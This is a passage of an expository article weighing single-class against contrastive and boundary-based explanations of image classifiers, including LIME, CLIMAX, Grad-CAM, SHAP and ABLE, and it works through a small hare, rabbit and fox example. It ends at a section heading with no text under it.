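# Should image explanations use all class probabilities and the decision boundary?

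## What a classifier outputs and what an image explanation explains

An image classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that assigns an image to one of a fixed list of classes, such as species of bird or types of tumour. Researchers compute a post-hoc explanation after the classifier has made a prediction, to show which parts of the image led to it. The explanation is usually a saliency map, which scores each pixel or region by importance. Developers use these maps to find out whether a network relies on, for example, an animal or the grass behind it. *Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) mentions a medical case in which explanations of this general kind exposed spurious signals in X-rays of hip fractures.

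A classifier computes a number for every class, but most of the well-known explanation methods use the number for only one class. Some researchers consider this a serious omission, because the classifier chooses a class only if its number is higher than all the others, while other researchers see nothing wrong with it.

### Logits, probabilities and margins

The last layer of a typical classifier produces one raw score per class, the logit. Write z_a for the logit of class a. The softmax function then turns the logits of all n classes into probabilities:

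p_a = exp(z_a) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_n))

Lerma and Lucas (2023) point out in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* that softmax outputs can be read as a probability distribution because they are positive and sum to one. The full list of these probabilities for one image is its class-probability vector. Softmax keeps the order of the logits, so the class with the highest logit also has the highest probability.

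A small invented classifier illustrates the quantities. It has three classes (hare, rabbit and fox) and divides an image into three patches, which show an animal's body, ears and face. The model is linear, so each patch adds a fixed amount to each logit, and a greyed-out patch adds nothing. For one image, the amounts are as follows.

| | Hare | Rabbit | Fox | Hare minus rabbit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
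| Body | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Ears | 0.7 | −0.3 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Face | −0.2 | 0.3 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Logit (sum) | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Probability | 0.574 | 0.348 | 0.078 | |

The classifier predicts hare. The body raises the hare logit more than any other part does, but it raises the rabbit logit by the same amount. It therefore separates both animals from the fox but not from each other. The ears favour the hare, while the face looks slightly more like a rabbit's.

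The right-hand column holds the margin of hare over rabbit, that is, the logit of one class minus the logit of the other. Margins have an exact relation to probabilities. When one divides p_a by p_b, the long denominator cancels and leaves exp(z_a) / exp(z_b), which is exp(z_a − z_b). Taking logarithms gives

log(p_a/p_b) = z_a − z_b

The left side is the log-odds of a against b. In the example, 0.574 divided by 0.348 is about 1.65, and the logarithm of 1.65 is about 0.5, which matches 2.0 − 1.5. The fox's logit cancels out. The class probabilities therefore determine the margin between every pair of classes, but not the logits themselves, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged (shift invariance).

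### At the image and around it

In the example, the hare logit of 2.0 is the highest, but if the rabbit logit were 3.0, the classifier would predict rabbit and the hare probability would be about 0.26. The hare probability is more informative than the hare logit because every other logit enters its denominator. But a hare probability of 0.574 doesn't show how the remaining 0.426 is divided. Nearly all of it might belong to one other class, or it might be spread over hundreds of classes. The class-probability vector shows this division.

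The class-probability vector for one image does not determine the position of the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which two classes tie for the highest score. A second classifier that returns the logits 2.0, 1.5 and 0 for every image would produce the same vector for this image as the one in the table, but it has no decision boundary. Telling the two classifiers apart requires querying them on other inputs. When the ears are dimmed to half strength, the three-patch classifier gives hare and rabbit the same logit, 1.65. Greying the ears out completely changes its prediction to rabbit, with a probability of 0.564 against 0.342 for hare. Greying out the body instead lowers the hare probability to 0.452, but hare still wins, and its logit margin over rabbit is still 0.5.

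In a linear model, one can also read the boundary off the weights. *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (Wang, Fredrikson and Datta, 2021) starts with a linear classifier for two classes. Such a classifier has a single flat boundary, and the direction at right angles to it (its normal vector) describes how the classifier separates the classes. The networks in the paper are only piecewise linear, so their boundaries consist of many flat segments, each from a condition that one class's score at least equals another's. The network's slope at the image may belong to the extension of a segment, where there is no actual boundary. Finding the exact nearest segment is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case, so Wang and colleagues approximate it by searching for the smallest change to the image that changes the predicted class.

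"Using more of the output" can mean recording more class probabilities for each input or running the classifier on more inputs. Some popular methods run the classifier on thousands of altered images but keep only one class's probability from each.

### Four standard methods

*Gradient maps.* The gradient of a class's score measures how fast the score changes as each pixel changes. Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, proposed explaining single predictions by the gradient of a class probability. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the idea to large image networks, using the logit instead of the probability. They treated the network as approximately linear near the image and took the absolute value of each pixel's gradient as that pixel's importance.

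*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) uses the feature maps of a late layer, which record where in the image the network has detected various patterns. It averages the gradient of one class's logit over each feature map to get a weight for that map, adds up the weighted maps, and sets negative values to zero so that only evidence in favour of the class remains. The result is a coarse heat map, 14 by 14 cells in some of the paper's networks.

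LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), needs no access to the inside of the classifier. It greys out random selections of superpixels (patches of adjoining, similar pixels) and records the classifier's probability for one class on each altered copy. It then fits a surrogate model, usually linear, to these probabilities, with copies closer to the original counting for more. The surrogate's weights are the importance scores. When there are several classes, Ribeiro and colleagues explain each one separately.

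*Shapley values* come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposed SHAP, a version in which the players are parts of the input and the payoff is the model's output. An image patch's value is the weighted average of how much the output changes when the patch is added to each possible subset of the other patches.

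All four methods require a person to choose a class first, and they generally give a different map for each class. Jethani and colleagues call such methods "class-dependent". For the hare logit in the three-patch example, the gradient is 1.5 for the body, 0.7 for the ears and −0.2 for the face. The Shapley values are the same if a greyed-out patch stands for a missing one, because in a linear model a patch adds the same amount whichever patches are already present. By both measures, the body is by far the most important patch. This correctly explains what raised the hare logit, but it doesn't help a person who thought the animal was a rabbit.

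### Fact and foil

Philosophers worked on that person's difficulty well before saliency maps existed. Peter Lipton's *Contrastive Explanation* (1990) starts from the view that we explain an event by giving its causes. But any event has many causes, and only some of them satisfy the person who asked. Lipton argues that a why-question is often a comparison, "why P rather than Q?", where P, the fact, happened and Q, the foil, did not. To answer it, we must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of not-Q, a requirement Lipton called the Difference Condition.

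The same cause can then explain a fact against one foil but not another. In *Making a Difference*, Lipton imagines a race at high altitude. If Johnson runs especially well at altitude and Christie does not, the altitude explains why Johnson won rather than Christie. It does not explain why Johnson won rather than Williams if Williams also runs especially well at altitude. Similarly, the body patch is a good answer to "why hare rather than fox?" but does not answer "why hare rather than rabbit?".

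Tim Miller, a computer scientist, brought these ideas into AI research. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, drew on a survey of more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, and concluded that people ask for contrastive explanations even when they don't state the foil. Miller (2018), in *Contrastive Explanation*, gives an example similar to the hare and the rabbit. A classifier labels a picture as a crow, and someone asks why it didn't choose magpie. Highlighting the beak, feathers, wings and feet is a poor reply because a magpie has all of those too. A better reply would point out that a magpie has white colouring. *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020) applies these terms to saliency maps, and classes Grad-CAM as a technique for answering "Why P?", as opposed to "Why P, rather than Q?".

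Miller's evidence is about how people explain things to one another. It gives good reason to think that users of a classifier will often want a contrast, but it is not direct evidence that any particular way of computing a map supplies one. The same survey concludes that citing probabilities in an explanation is less effective than citing causes. That conclusion applies to what users are told, and a researcher can compute a map from probabilities without showing them to users.

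Not everyone accepts that all explanation is contrastive. The philosopher Dennis Temple argued that "why P rather than Q?" is an ordinary question about a compound fact, "why P and not Q?". Lipton replied that this would demand too much, because answering it would require full explanations of both P and not-Q when the questioner wanted only the difference. Jeroen Van Bouwel and Erik Weber, whose objection Miller reports, hold that some questions have no foil. People ask them out of curiosity about how a fact came to be, and ask contrastive questions only when something surprises them. If they are right, "what in this picture is evidence for a hare?" is a good question, and a map of one class may be a good answer.

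A user who asks "why hare?" has not named a foil, and a network with a thousand classes has 999 candidates. On Lipton's analysis, reading the question as "why hare rather than anything else?" brings back the whole list of causes. The class probabilities suggest one way to choose a foil, since rabbit at 0.348 is a closer rival than fox at 0.078, but the user may have had a class other than the runner-up in mind. Lipton also left open what to do when several differences have opposite effects, as they do here, where the ears add 1.0 to the margin of hare over rabbit and the face subtracts 0.5.

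### The positions

The question is whether an explanation of an image classification should use the probabilities of all the classes or the boundary between them, or whether the score of one class is enough. The argument for using one class is that evidence for a hare is worth seeing by itself. When Simonyan and colleagues generated images typical of a class, they preferred the logit because a probability can be raised merely by lowering the scores of other classes. Nanavati and Prasad (2023), in *CLIMAX*, object that LIME addresses "why this class?" but not "why not the others?", and fit their surrogate model to log-odds instead. Other methods, such as the weighted contrast of Wang and Wang (2022), subtract the maps of rival classes from the map of the predicted one. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025) retested weighted contrast in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*.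 Jethani and colleagues want a single map that scores regions by how well they preserve all the class probabilities together. Wang and colleagues base their explanation on the nearest piece of the decision boundary, which they have to move away from the original image to find.

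## The argument that LIME cannot show contrast

For each altered copy of an image, a classifier returns a probability for every class, but LIME uses only one of them. Nanavati and Prasad argue that LIME therefore cannot explain why a classifier chose one class over another. They also object that the altered copies may all belong to the same class. Their method, CLIMAX, changes both the copies and the number that the surrogate model is fitted to reproduce.

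### The complaint

LIME fits its surrogate by weighted least squares. For one class, it looks for the patch scores φ that minimise

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − φ·z)²

The sum runs over the altered copies of the image. For each copy, z marks every patch as kept (1) or greyed out (0), f(z) is the probability the model gives the class, and φ·z is the sum of the kept patches' scores. The factor π(z) gives more weight to copies closer to the original.

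To explain a second class, one replaces f(z) with the probability of that class and fits again. Ribeiro and colleagues did this for the three most probable classes of a photograph and printed a map for each. The fit for hare does not use the probability of rabbit. If the same patches raise both probabilities, the two maps will look alike, and the formula has no term that would make them differ.

Suppose the classifier labels every altered copy of a hare photograph as hare, with probabilities between 0.90 and 0.98. A linear regression can still use these probabilities to produce a map for hare. It can also produce a map for rabbit from the small rabbit probabilities, even though the classifier never chose rabbit. Nanavati and Prasad think a classifier should be used to explain a classifier, so they replace the linear regression with a logistic regression, the standard linear model for telling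 two classes apart. Logistic regression needs examples of both classes, so fitting it requires first finding inputs that the black box classifies differently.

*LIMETREE* (2025), a later paper on surrogates for several classes, adds that a map for class A compares A with all the other classes at once, without showing how those classes share the remaining probability. It also notes that surrogates fitted separately may rely on different patches, which makes their maps hard to combine. Its solution is a single decision tree in which each leaf predicts the probabilities of all the chosen classes.

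Nanavati and Prasad, like Miller, hold that people want contrastive explanations. Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues (2023), in *Rather a Nurse than a Physician*, tested a related claim, that people explain contrastively. Annotators marked the evidence for a label in 100 texts from a dataset of biographies, with and without reference to an alternative label. The two sets of markings agreed closely, and explanations computed from language models in the two ways matched the human markings equally well. They conclude that people do not necessarily explain contrastively. The result concerns text, and highlighting words leaves little room for a contrast to appear, because a phrase that suggests a nurse often also distinguishes a nurse from a physician. Still, the result weakens the assumption that a contrastive map will automatically look more natural to people.

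### How CLIMAX works

CLIMAX has two variants. The first, L-CLIMAX, keeps LIME's formula and changes only the target. Instead of the probability f(z), the surrogate has to reproduce

ℓ(z) = log( f(z) / (1 − f(z)) )

which is the log-odds of the class against everything else. A probability of 0.5 becomes 0, while 0.9 becomes 2.2 and 0.99 becomes 4.6. Nanavati and Prasad point out that this takes only a slight change to existing LIME code.

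The second variant, CE-CLIMAX, fits the logistic regression directly. The surrogate turns its sum of patch scores into a probability, g(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−φ·z)), and one compares g with f by their cross-entropy, a standard measure of the mismatch between two sets of probabilities. The paper prints the task as minimising

Σ f(z) log g(z) + (1 − f(z)) log(1 − g(z))

This expression is largest when g equals f, so minimising it as printed would drive the surrogate as far from the classifier as possible. The paper presumably left out the minus sign of the usual cross-entropy by mistake. A more important difference is that CE-CLIMAX also drops the factor π(z), so a copy far from the original counts as much as a close one.

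Both variants need a sample that contains more than one class. Nanavati and Prasad first make copies of the original by adding Gaussian noise, and increase the spread of the noise until every class appears. The rarer classes will usually still have too few copies, so the paper offers two ways to add more. Random oversampling repeats copies from the rarer classes until every class has the same number. The other method fits a Gaussian mixture model, which describes the copies as overlapping clusters, one per class, and draws new copies from the clusters with fewer copies. The published algorithm identifies the minority classes by the number of copies in each cluster, which works only if the clusters match the classes.

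Oversampling leaves many near-duplicates, so an optional last step thins them out. It fits the surrogate once on all the copies, then uses influence functions to estimate how much the fit would change without each copy. These estimates set the probability of keeping each copy, and the final surrogate is fitted to the copies that remain.

### What the experiments measured

The numerical tests use four tabular datasets, on breast cancer, Parkinson's disease, diabetes and radar signals from the ionosphere, with a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote) as the black box. Nanavati and Prasad explained 10 instances from each dataset 20 times, with between 500 and 2,500 altered copies, and compared the five highest-ranked features from run to run. They scored stability by dividing the number of features that two lists share by the number that appear in either, so two lists with four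 features in common score 0.67. The version of CLIMAX with cross-entropy and a Gaussian mixture did best, and it was more stable than LIME and two of LIME's descendants, BayLIME and S-LIME, on every dataset.

This is a useful property, but it has little to do with contrast. A method that named the same five features for every input would get a perfect score. *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025), a survey of LIME's many variants, lists stability as a separate problem from locality, fidelity, interpretability and efficiency. A method can improve stability without considering other classes. In a later comparison on six tabular datasets, *ABLE* (Khadka, Lei and colleagues, 2025) reports an average overlap of 0.878 for LIME and 0.903 for GLIME, which mainly builds LIME's distance weights into the sampling. The four datasets in the CLIMAX experiment also have only two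 classes each, so there is only one possible foil and no need to choose between rivals.

A second table in the paper, which bears more directly on the argument, gives the surrogate's precision and recall on its own sample, averaged over the classes. For breast cancer, a sample drawn in LIME's way gives 0.475 and 0.5. A model that always predicts the same class would get exactly these values on a sample in which 95% of the copies belong to that class. This strongly suggests that the ordinary sample contained hardly any copies from the other side of the decision boundary, as Nanavati and Prasad say. Random oversampling raises the values to 0.954 and 0.947, and the Gaussian mixture raises them to 0.85 and 0.81. For the other three datasets the starting values are less extreme (0.75 and 0.75 for diabetes, for instance), and oversampling improves them too. Some of the gain from random oversampling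 may be an artefact, because a surrogate that gets one copy right also gets all its duplicates right. Nanavati and Prasad note that repeating copies adds no information.

For images, the evidence is a visual comparison of CLIMAX's and LIME's maps on handwritten digits from the MNIST collection, which Nanavati and Prasad divided into patches. CLIMAX marks the upper half of a 3 as evidence for 3 and leaves the lower half, which a 5 shares, neutral. LIME tends to highlight a large area that includes the background around the digit. Nanavati and Prasad attribute this mainly to the fact that LIME does not use the other class probabilities or the decision boundary. The pictures are consistent with that explanation, but CLIMAX differs from LIME in its target, its sampling and its weighting, and no experiment on images changes one of these while holding the others fixed. The paper also does not measure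 how contrastive any of the maps are.

### What the log-odds add

Nanavati and Prasad write that CLIMAX, unlike LIME, has access to all the class probabilities. With two classes, LIME has them too, since the second probability is one minus the first. With more than two, L-CLIMAX's target, the log-odds log(p / (1 − p)), still depends only on p, because the other classes enter only through their total, 1 − p. Anyone who knows the hare probability on every copy can work out L-CLIMAX's target on every copy, and vice versa. The one-against-the-rest difficulty that *LIMETREE* finds in LIME therefore applies equally to L-CLIMAX and CE-CLIMAX.

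The log-odds do change the scale, by stretching small differences in probability near zero and one. A patch that raises a probability from 0.99 to 0.999 therefore gets a tiny score from LIME and a large one from L-CLIMAX. In the middle of the range the two scales are almost proportional, as the three-patch classifier shows. Its image has eight possible copies, because each patch is either present or greyed out. Suppose a surrogate is fitted to the probabilities of all eight, with an intercept and equal weights. A patch's score is then the average probability over the copies that contain it minus the average over the copies that lack it. *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) derives what LIME's scores converge to as the number of copies grows, and shows that they approach this same difference when distance hardly affects the weights.

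| Target of the fit | Body | Ears | Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hare probability (LIME) | 0.116 | 0.214 | −0.092 |
| Rabbit probability (LIME) | 0.095 | −0.176 | 0.096 |
| Fox probability (LIME) | −0.211 | −0.037 | −0.004 |
| Hare probability minus rabbit probability | 0.021 | 0.390 | −0.188 |
| Log-odds of hare against the rest (L-CLIMAX) | 0.494 | 0.897 | −0.397 |
| Log-odds of hare against rabbit | 0 | 1.0 | −0.5 |

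L-CLIMAX ranks the patches in the same order as LIME does for the hare. LIME gives the body 54% of the ears' score and L-CLIMAX gives it 55%, so their heat maps would be indistinguishable. Both scores are substantial because the fox is part of "the rest", and L-CLIMAX is no more helpful than LIME in answering the question about the rabbit.

The intercept matters far more here than the log-odds. Nanavati and Prasad print both LIME's formula and their own without one, whereas Garreau and Mardaoui include it when they describe LIME's default fit. Without an intercept, the surrogate has to return zero when every patch is grey. This means a hare probability of zero for LIME and one half for L-CLIMAX, but the classifier gives one third. With this constraint, LIME's scores become 0.283, 0.381 and 0.075, and L-CLIMAX's become 0.145, 0.548 and −0.747. The face is now the most important patch for L-CLIMAX,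 and LIME counts it as evidence for the hare. Someone who compared two programs that differed in this detail could easily attribute the intercept's effect to the log-odds.

### LIME's maps taken together

The first three rows of the table add up to zero in every column, apart from rounding. The same would happen with any image, because the probabilities of all the classes sum to one on every copy. A least-squares fit is linear in its target, so fitting the sum of two targets gives the same scores as fitting each target separately and adding the results. The maps for all the classes must therefore add up to the map for a target that is one on every copy. An intercept of one fits that target perfectly, with a score of zero for every patch.

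Garreau and Mardaoui proved the linearity for LIME's image version, up to sampling noise and a small error from regularisation. Nanavati and Prasad's closed-form solution for LIME also shows it, since the solution multiplies the list of probabilities by a matrix that depends only on the copies and their weights.

With two classes, one map is therefore the exact negative of the other, which is about as strong a contrast as possible. With more classes, subtracting the rabbit map from the hare map gives exactly the map LIME would have produced for the difference between the two probabilities. In the fourth row of the table, the body's score is almost zero, and the scores of the ears and the face are in a ratio of about 2 to −1, as they are in the margin of hare over rabbit. Two ordinary LIME maps are therefore enough to answer "why hare rather than rabbit?", and they give a better answer than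 L-CLIMAX does. If one prefers log-odds to differences of probabilities, the target to fit is log(p_hare / p_rabbit), which for this classifier equals the margin exactly. Unlike the log-odds of hare against all the other classes, this target specifies rabbit as the rival class.

The property holds only if all the fits use the same copies and weights, and some common settings break it. Ridge regression, which discourages large scores by penalising their squares, is still linear, so it preserves the property as long as every class gets the same penalty and the intercept is not penalised. Feature selection can break the property by keeping different patches for different classes. In their image experiments, Ribeiro and colleagues first used the lasso, a method that sets many scores to exactly zero, to pick the ten most useful patches for a class, and then fitted only those. Keeping just one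 patch per class in the example would leave the ears for both the hare and the rabbit, and the body for the fox. The maps would then add up to −0.211 for the body and 0.037 for the ears. A zero in such a map may mean that the patch has no effect or only that it was not selected, and subtracting one map from another makes these cases hard to separate. The usual display of positive scores alone loses even more, since it hides the rabbit's score of −0.176 for the ears, which means that they count against that class.

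Part of the original complaint still holds. A sum of zero over a thousand classes barely constrains any particular pair, so the two leading classes can both have high scores for the same patch if the other 998 offset them. The table shows a mild case, where the body scores 0.116 and 0.095 for the two classes, and someone who sees only the hare map may take the body for a reason to reject the rabbit. Nanavati and Prasad are right that LIME does nothing to prevent this, but their change of target does not prevent it either.

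### Sampling on both sides of the boundary

That leaves the sampling, which may well be where CLIMAX departs from LIME. If all the copies lie on one side of the decision boundary, a surrogate can only extrapolate to where the predicted class changes. For a classifier that is linear in its logits, extrapolation does no harm. Among the eight copies in the three-patch example, hare is the top class in four and rabbit in two, and the other two are ties. Counting the two rabbit copies twice balances hare against rabbit but barely changes LIME's scores for the hare, which become 0.109, 0.214 and −0.092. The fox is never the top class outright, so repeating copies cannot supply examples of it. Balanced sampling can matter only where the classifier is nonlinear, as deep networks are, so that its behaviour around the image differs from its behaviour at the boundary.

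CLIMAX widens the neighbourhood to bring in a second class. Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018), in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*, had already argued that LIME's neighbourhood is too wide. They say LIME's version for tabular data draws copies from the spread of the entire dataset, whichever instance it is explaining, and relies on distance weights to make the fit local. They trained a random forest on two interlocking half-moons of points and drew the boundary that LIME's surrogate implied for three of them. The three lines had similar slopes, but the forest's real boundary ran in a different direction near each point. Features that matter across the whole dataset had masked those that mattered locally. If this diagnosis is right, widening the sample further is the wrong fix. L-CLIMAX at least keeps the distance weights, which discount many of the distant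 copies that widening adds. CE-CLIMAX has no such weights to keep its fit local.

Laugel and colleagues proposed moving the sample instead of stretching it. Their method, Local Surrogate, searches in growing spheres around the instance until it finds the nearest point that the classifier labels differently. It then draws its copies from a small ball around that point, where both classes occur, and fits the surrogate there. They compared it with LIME by drawing new points close to the original instance and checking how well each surrogate reproduced the classifier's labels, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The test points surrounded the instance, not the boundary point, so the test did not favour Local Surrogate by construction. LIME scored 0.67 and Local Surrogate 0.85 on a credit dataset, and 0.85 and 0.98 on data about tennis matches. Giving LIME narrower distance weights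 raised its score slightly on the credit data, to 0.70, and lowered it slightly on the tennis data, to 0.83. *ExpProof* (2025) reports that BorderLIME, a boundary-centred variant of LIME, gives consistently higher fidelity than the standard version when the black box is a neural network.

These results are all for tables of numbers. In an image, a ball around a boundary point has as many dimensions as there are pixels, and the number of samples needed to fill it grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. *Explaining Predictions by Approximating the Local Decision Boundary* (Vlassopoulos, van Erven and colleagues, 2020) avoids this by working in a compressed representation of the images, learned with a variational autoencoder (a network that encodes an image as a short list of numbers and decodes it again). The method searches for the boundary along straight lines between the encoded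 image and nearby training images of the other class, samples around the closest crossing, and fits a logistic regression to the labels. The regression's scores refer to attributes the user has defined, such as "smiling", rather than to image patches.

They also built a test with a known answer. A program drew 128-by-128-pixel pictures of irises from five parameters, including petal length and colour, and two linear rules on these parameters decided each flower's class. A network learned the classes with 98.75% accuracy, so its boundary had to lie close to the true one. They then compared each explanation with the nearer of the two true rules using cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction. Over 50 test images, the similarity averaged 0.858 for the boundary-centred surrogate and 0.570 for a surrogate with LIME's sampling. Yet LIME's sample was already nearly balanced, with an average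 of 47.7% of its points in one class, against 50.2% for the boundary-centred surrogate.

This is evidence against the idea that LIME's problem is a lack of class balance. A sample can contain both classes in equal numbers and still lie too far from the relevant part of the boundary to show its direction. The evidence is limited, though, because 47.7% is an average, so individual samples could have been badly unbalanced in opposite directions, and because one surrogate was fitted to labels and the other to probabilities. The boundary-centred method also had almost no advantage on photographs of celebrities, where the distance to the boundary along the explanation's direction was 2.0, compared with 2.1 for LIME's sampling. Vlassopoulos and colleagues suggest that the network's probabilities for these photographs rise roughly at right angles to the boundary, in which case sampling around the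 image finds the same direction as sampling at the boundary.

The same paper argues against using class probabilities in explanations, because classifiers learn to get labels right and their probabilities are often badly calibrated. Someone refused a mortgage will want to know what would have changed the decision, not what would have lowered the estimated risk of default from 0.62 to 0.61. Nanavati and Prasad cite this work and say that CLIMAX also explains the decision boundary. But L-CLIMAX fits the log-odds at every copy, near the boundary or far from it, so its scores also depend on how the probability changes where the decision is not in doubt.

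ABLE, a method by Khadka and colleagues, targets the boundary most directly. It takes random points near the instance and pushes each one over the boundary with an adversarial attack, a search for the smallest change that alters the classifier's answer. A second attack pushes the point back. Each starting point yields a pair of nearby points on opposite sides, so the sample is both balanced between classes and close to the boundary. On six tabular datasets and three kinds of network, the surrogate accounted for 83% to 91% of the variation in the classifier's probabilities, depending on the attack, against about 50% for LIME. The comparison is not entirely even, because Khadka and colleagues scored each method on points from its own neighbourhood, and ABLE's was deliberately small. When they enlarged its radius from 0.2 to 1.0, ABLE's result with 150 starting points fell slightly, from 90.8%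 to 89.0%.

There is no agreement on how local a surrogate should be. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, showed that a poor choice of LIME's parameters can make it miss important features even when the black box is linear. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (2021) argues that no single level of locality is right and recommends fitting surrogates over a range of neighbourhoods, because a surrogate that holds over a larger region tells the user more. Unlike CLIMAX, *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) draws all its copies from close around the instance. It fits several linear pieces instead of a single straight line, so the surrogate can follow a bend in the boundary if the copies reach it. If the instance lies deep inside its class, they do not, and the surrogate describes how the class probability varies in a region where the model always predicts the same class.

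With more than two classes, there are several boundaries to sample near. Vlassopoulos and colleagues deal only with two-class problems. Khadka and colleagues let the first attack end in any other class, direct the second back to the starting class, and fit a softmax surrogate, which has a separate set of scores for each class. Such a surrogate uses the other probabilities in the way claimed for CLIMAX. If it were fitted to the full class-probability vectors of the eight copies, it would reproduce the three-patch classifier exactly, and the differences between its hare and rabbit scores would be 0, 1.0 and −0.5. But ABLE fits it to pairs that straddle whichever boundary the attack reaches first. For a photograph of a hare, that is probably the boundary with rabbit, so explaining why the animal is not a fox would require an attack aimed at the fox class.

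## The case for explaining one class at a time

CLIMAX and ABLE are designed for users who want to know what separates one class from another. Defenders of single-class explanation instead want to know what in this image counts as evidence for, say, a hare. Features that hares share with rabbits belong in the answer, because they are still evidence for a hare. Simonyan and colleagues built their saliency maps for this purpose, to show the "spatial support" of a class.

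In the three-patch example, the logit map for rabbit gives the body 1.5, the ears −0.3 and the face 0.3. The map for hare gives them 1.5, 0.7 and −0.2. Both maps correctly rank the body first, since it adds more to each logit than any other patch does. A map of the margin of hare over rabbit gives the body zero. Someone who saw only that map could easily conclude that the classifier ignores the body, even though greying it out would remove three quarters of the hare logit.

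### What can raise or lower a probability

Simonyan and colleagues object that a class's probability can rise merely because other scores fall. In the three-patch example, lowering the rabbit logit from 1.5 to 0.5 raises the hare probability from 0.574 to 0.736, although the image contains no more evidence of a hare. They encountered this problem when generating images by changing a blank image step by step, with a penalty on extreme pixel values. They also tried maximising the probability instead of the logit, but the resulting images did not show the class clearly. They then used the logit for saliency maps too, without comparing the two scores there. Their evidence is therefore weaker for maps, which depend on the score's slope at a real photograph and involve no long search.

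The same ambiguity affects explanations of real photographs. In *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017) replace each small patch of an image with content that plausibly fits its surroundings and record how the output changes. They point out that a class's probability may drop because there is less evidence for it or because another class has become more likely. In one example, a network correctly recognises a cockatoo, and the map for its output probability marks the bird's face as evidence for "cockatoo" and parts of its body as evidence against. They think those parts are probably evidence for the network's second choice, a white wolf.

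The map gives negative scores to the cockatoo's body, which is hardly evidence against a cockatoo in the ordinary sense. The scores make sense only to a reader who knows that the runner-up class was wolf, and the map does not name the runner-up. A logit map avoids this problem but leaves out the wolf class.

### Several objects, or one class in many images

When a photograph contains several objects, more than one label can be correct, but softmax still makes the class probabilities sum to one. In a picture of a dog and a cat, making the dog clearer therefore lowers the cat's probability, even if the cat remains clearly visible. A contrastive map for "cat" may then mark the dog as evidence against the cat, which doesn't help someone who wants to know where the network detects a cat.

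Wang and Wang, in *Why Not Other Classes?*, argue for contrastive explanations but accept that explaining a single logit is adequate in two cases. The first is regression, where the relation between outputs does not matter. The second is a two-class model with one output, where the explanation is already contrastive because more evidence for one class is less for the other. A classifier that predicts each label separately is closer to regression than to softmax, so a single logit should be adequate there too.

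The dog-and-cat case does not always favour the logit. *Score-CAM* (2019) introduces a relative of Grad-CAM that weights each feature map by the score a class receives when the image is masked to the area the map marks. On a photograph of a boxer dog and a tiger cat, the heatmap for "cat" covered both animals when the weights were logits, but separated them when the weights were probabilities. This is a single image, and Score-CAM uses the size of a logit where Grad-CAM uses its gradient, so the result may not carry over. The dog may also have really raised the cat logit, since both animals have fur, ears and paws, in which case the heatmap reflected the logit accurately but located the cat poorly.

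Jethani and colleagues generally prefer one map for all the classes, but they make an exception when a researcher studies a single fixed class across every input. Their example is a model that predicts which molecules stop a species of bacterium from growing. A chemist wants to know which chemical groups raise that prediction, to design better molecules, and has no interest in what else the model might have predicted. Jethani and colleagues add that nobody has settled how best to evaluate explanations of this kind.

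Their example probably has only two outcomes, inhibition or no inhibition, so it does not really test the choice between explaining one class and explaining many. A developer who wants to know everything that a thousand-class network treats as evidence for "hare", over a large collection of photographs, has a similar aim but many other classes to ignore. Jethani and colleagues think that a user of class-dependent maps who wants to understand a single prediction should look at the map for every class, which they consider a significant and perhaps unrealistic burden. The developer avoids this burden because they need only the maps for "hare".

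### Finding the object

Wang and Wang conclude that explanations based on logits locate the object better, while those based on probabilities focus on the contrast among classes. They say the choice should depend on the explanation's purpose. Their main experiments measure how probabilities change after blurring or masking, not how well the maps match the object's outline, so this concession about location rests largely on how the maps look.

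Other work has measured how well maps locate objects, but did not compare them with a probability map. Simonyan and colleagues entered their logit maps in a 2013 competition to draw boxes around objects. Because a map might mark only the most distinctive part of an object, they took the top 5% of pixels as a sample of the object's colours and used a segmentation program to find the rest. The error rate was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, but their network was trained on image labels alone, without boxes. Arrighi, Belloni and colleagues (2026), in *On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning*, applied Grad-CAM to a network trained in the usual way on 50 ImageNet classes. The highest point of the map fell inside the object's outline in 84% of the images.

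A map for one class may be enough for a developer who wants to check whether a network relies on the animal or the grass. But Wang and Wang warn that a map that outlines the object well is not necessarily a good explanation. A network may recognise a class by something other than the object, such as a person in the corner of the picture, and a faithful map would then highlight the person instead of the object.

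### Which score researchers explain now

The predicted-class logit is still a common target for explanations. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) compute both plain gradients and integrated gradients of this logit. (Integrated gradients average the gradient along a path from a blank image to the real one.) Arrighi and colleagues also explain the predicted class rather than the correct label, because they think it better reflects the model's decision.

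Papers differ, though, in which class and which score they use. For images of rocks, *Evaluating classification and explainability in multimodal petrographic image analysis* (2026) uses the logit of the true class, whether or not the network predicted it. Jethani and colleagues warn that choosing the true class can leak the correct label into the explanation. *From Attribution to Action* (2025) defines Grad-CAM on the class probability, although the original method used the score before softmax.

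Software explains part of this pattern. Wang and Wang note that programmers usually build classifiers in PyTorch, a widely used library, without a final softmax layer. An explanation tool that takes the model's output therefore gets logits, even when the method's inventors meant it for probabilities. Wang and Wang found this mismatch in the popular packages Captum and TorchRay. The frequent use of logits is therefore weak evidence that researchers considered and rejected the alternatives.

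### The class-sensitivity test

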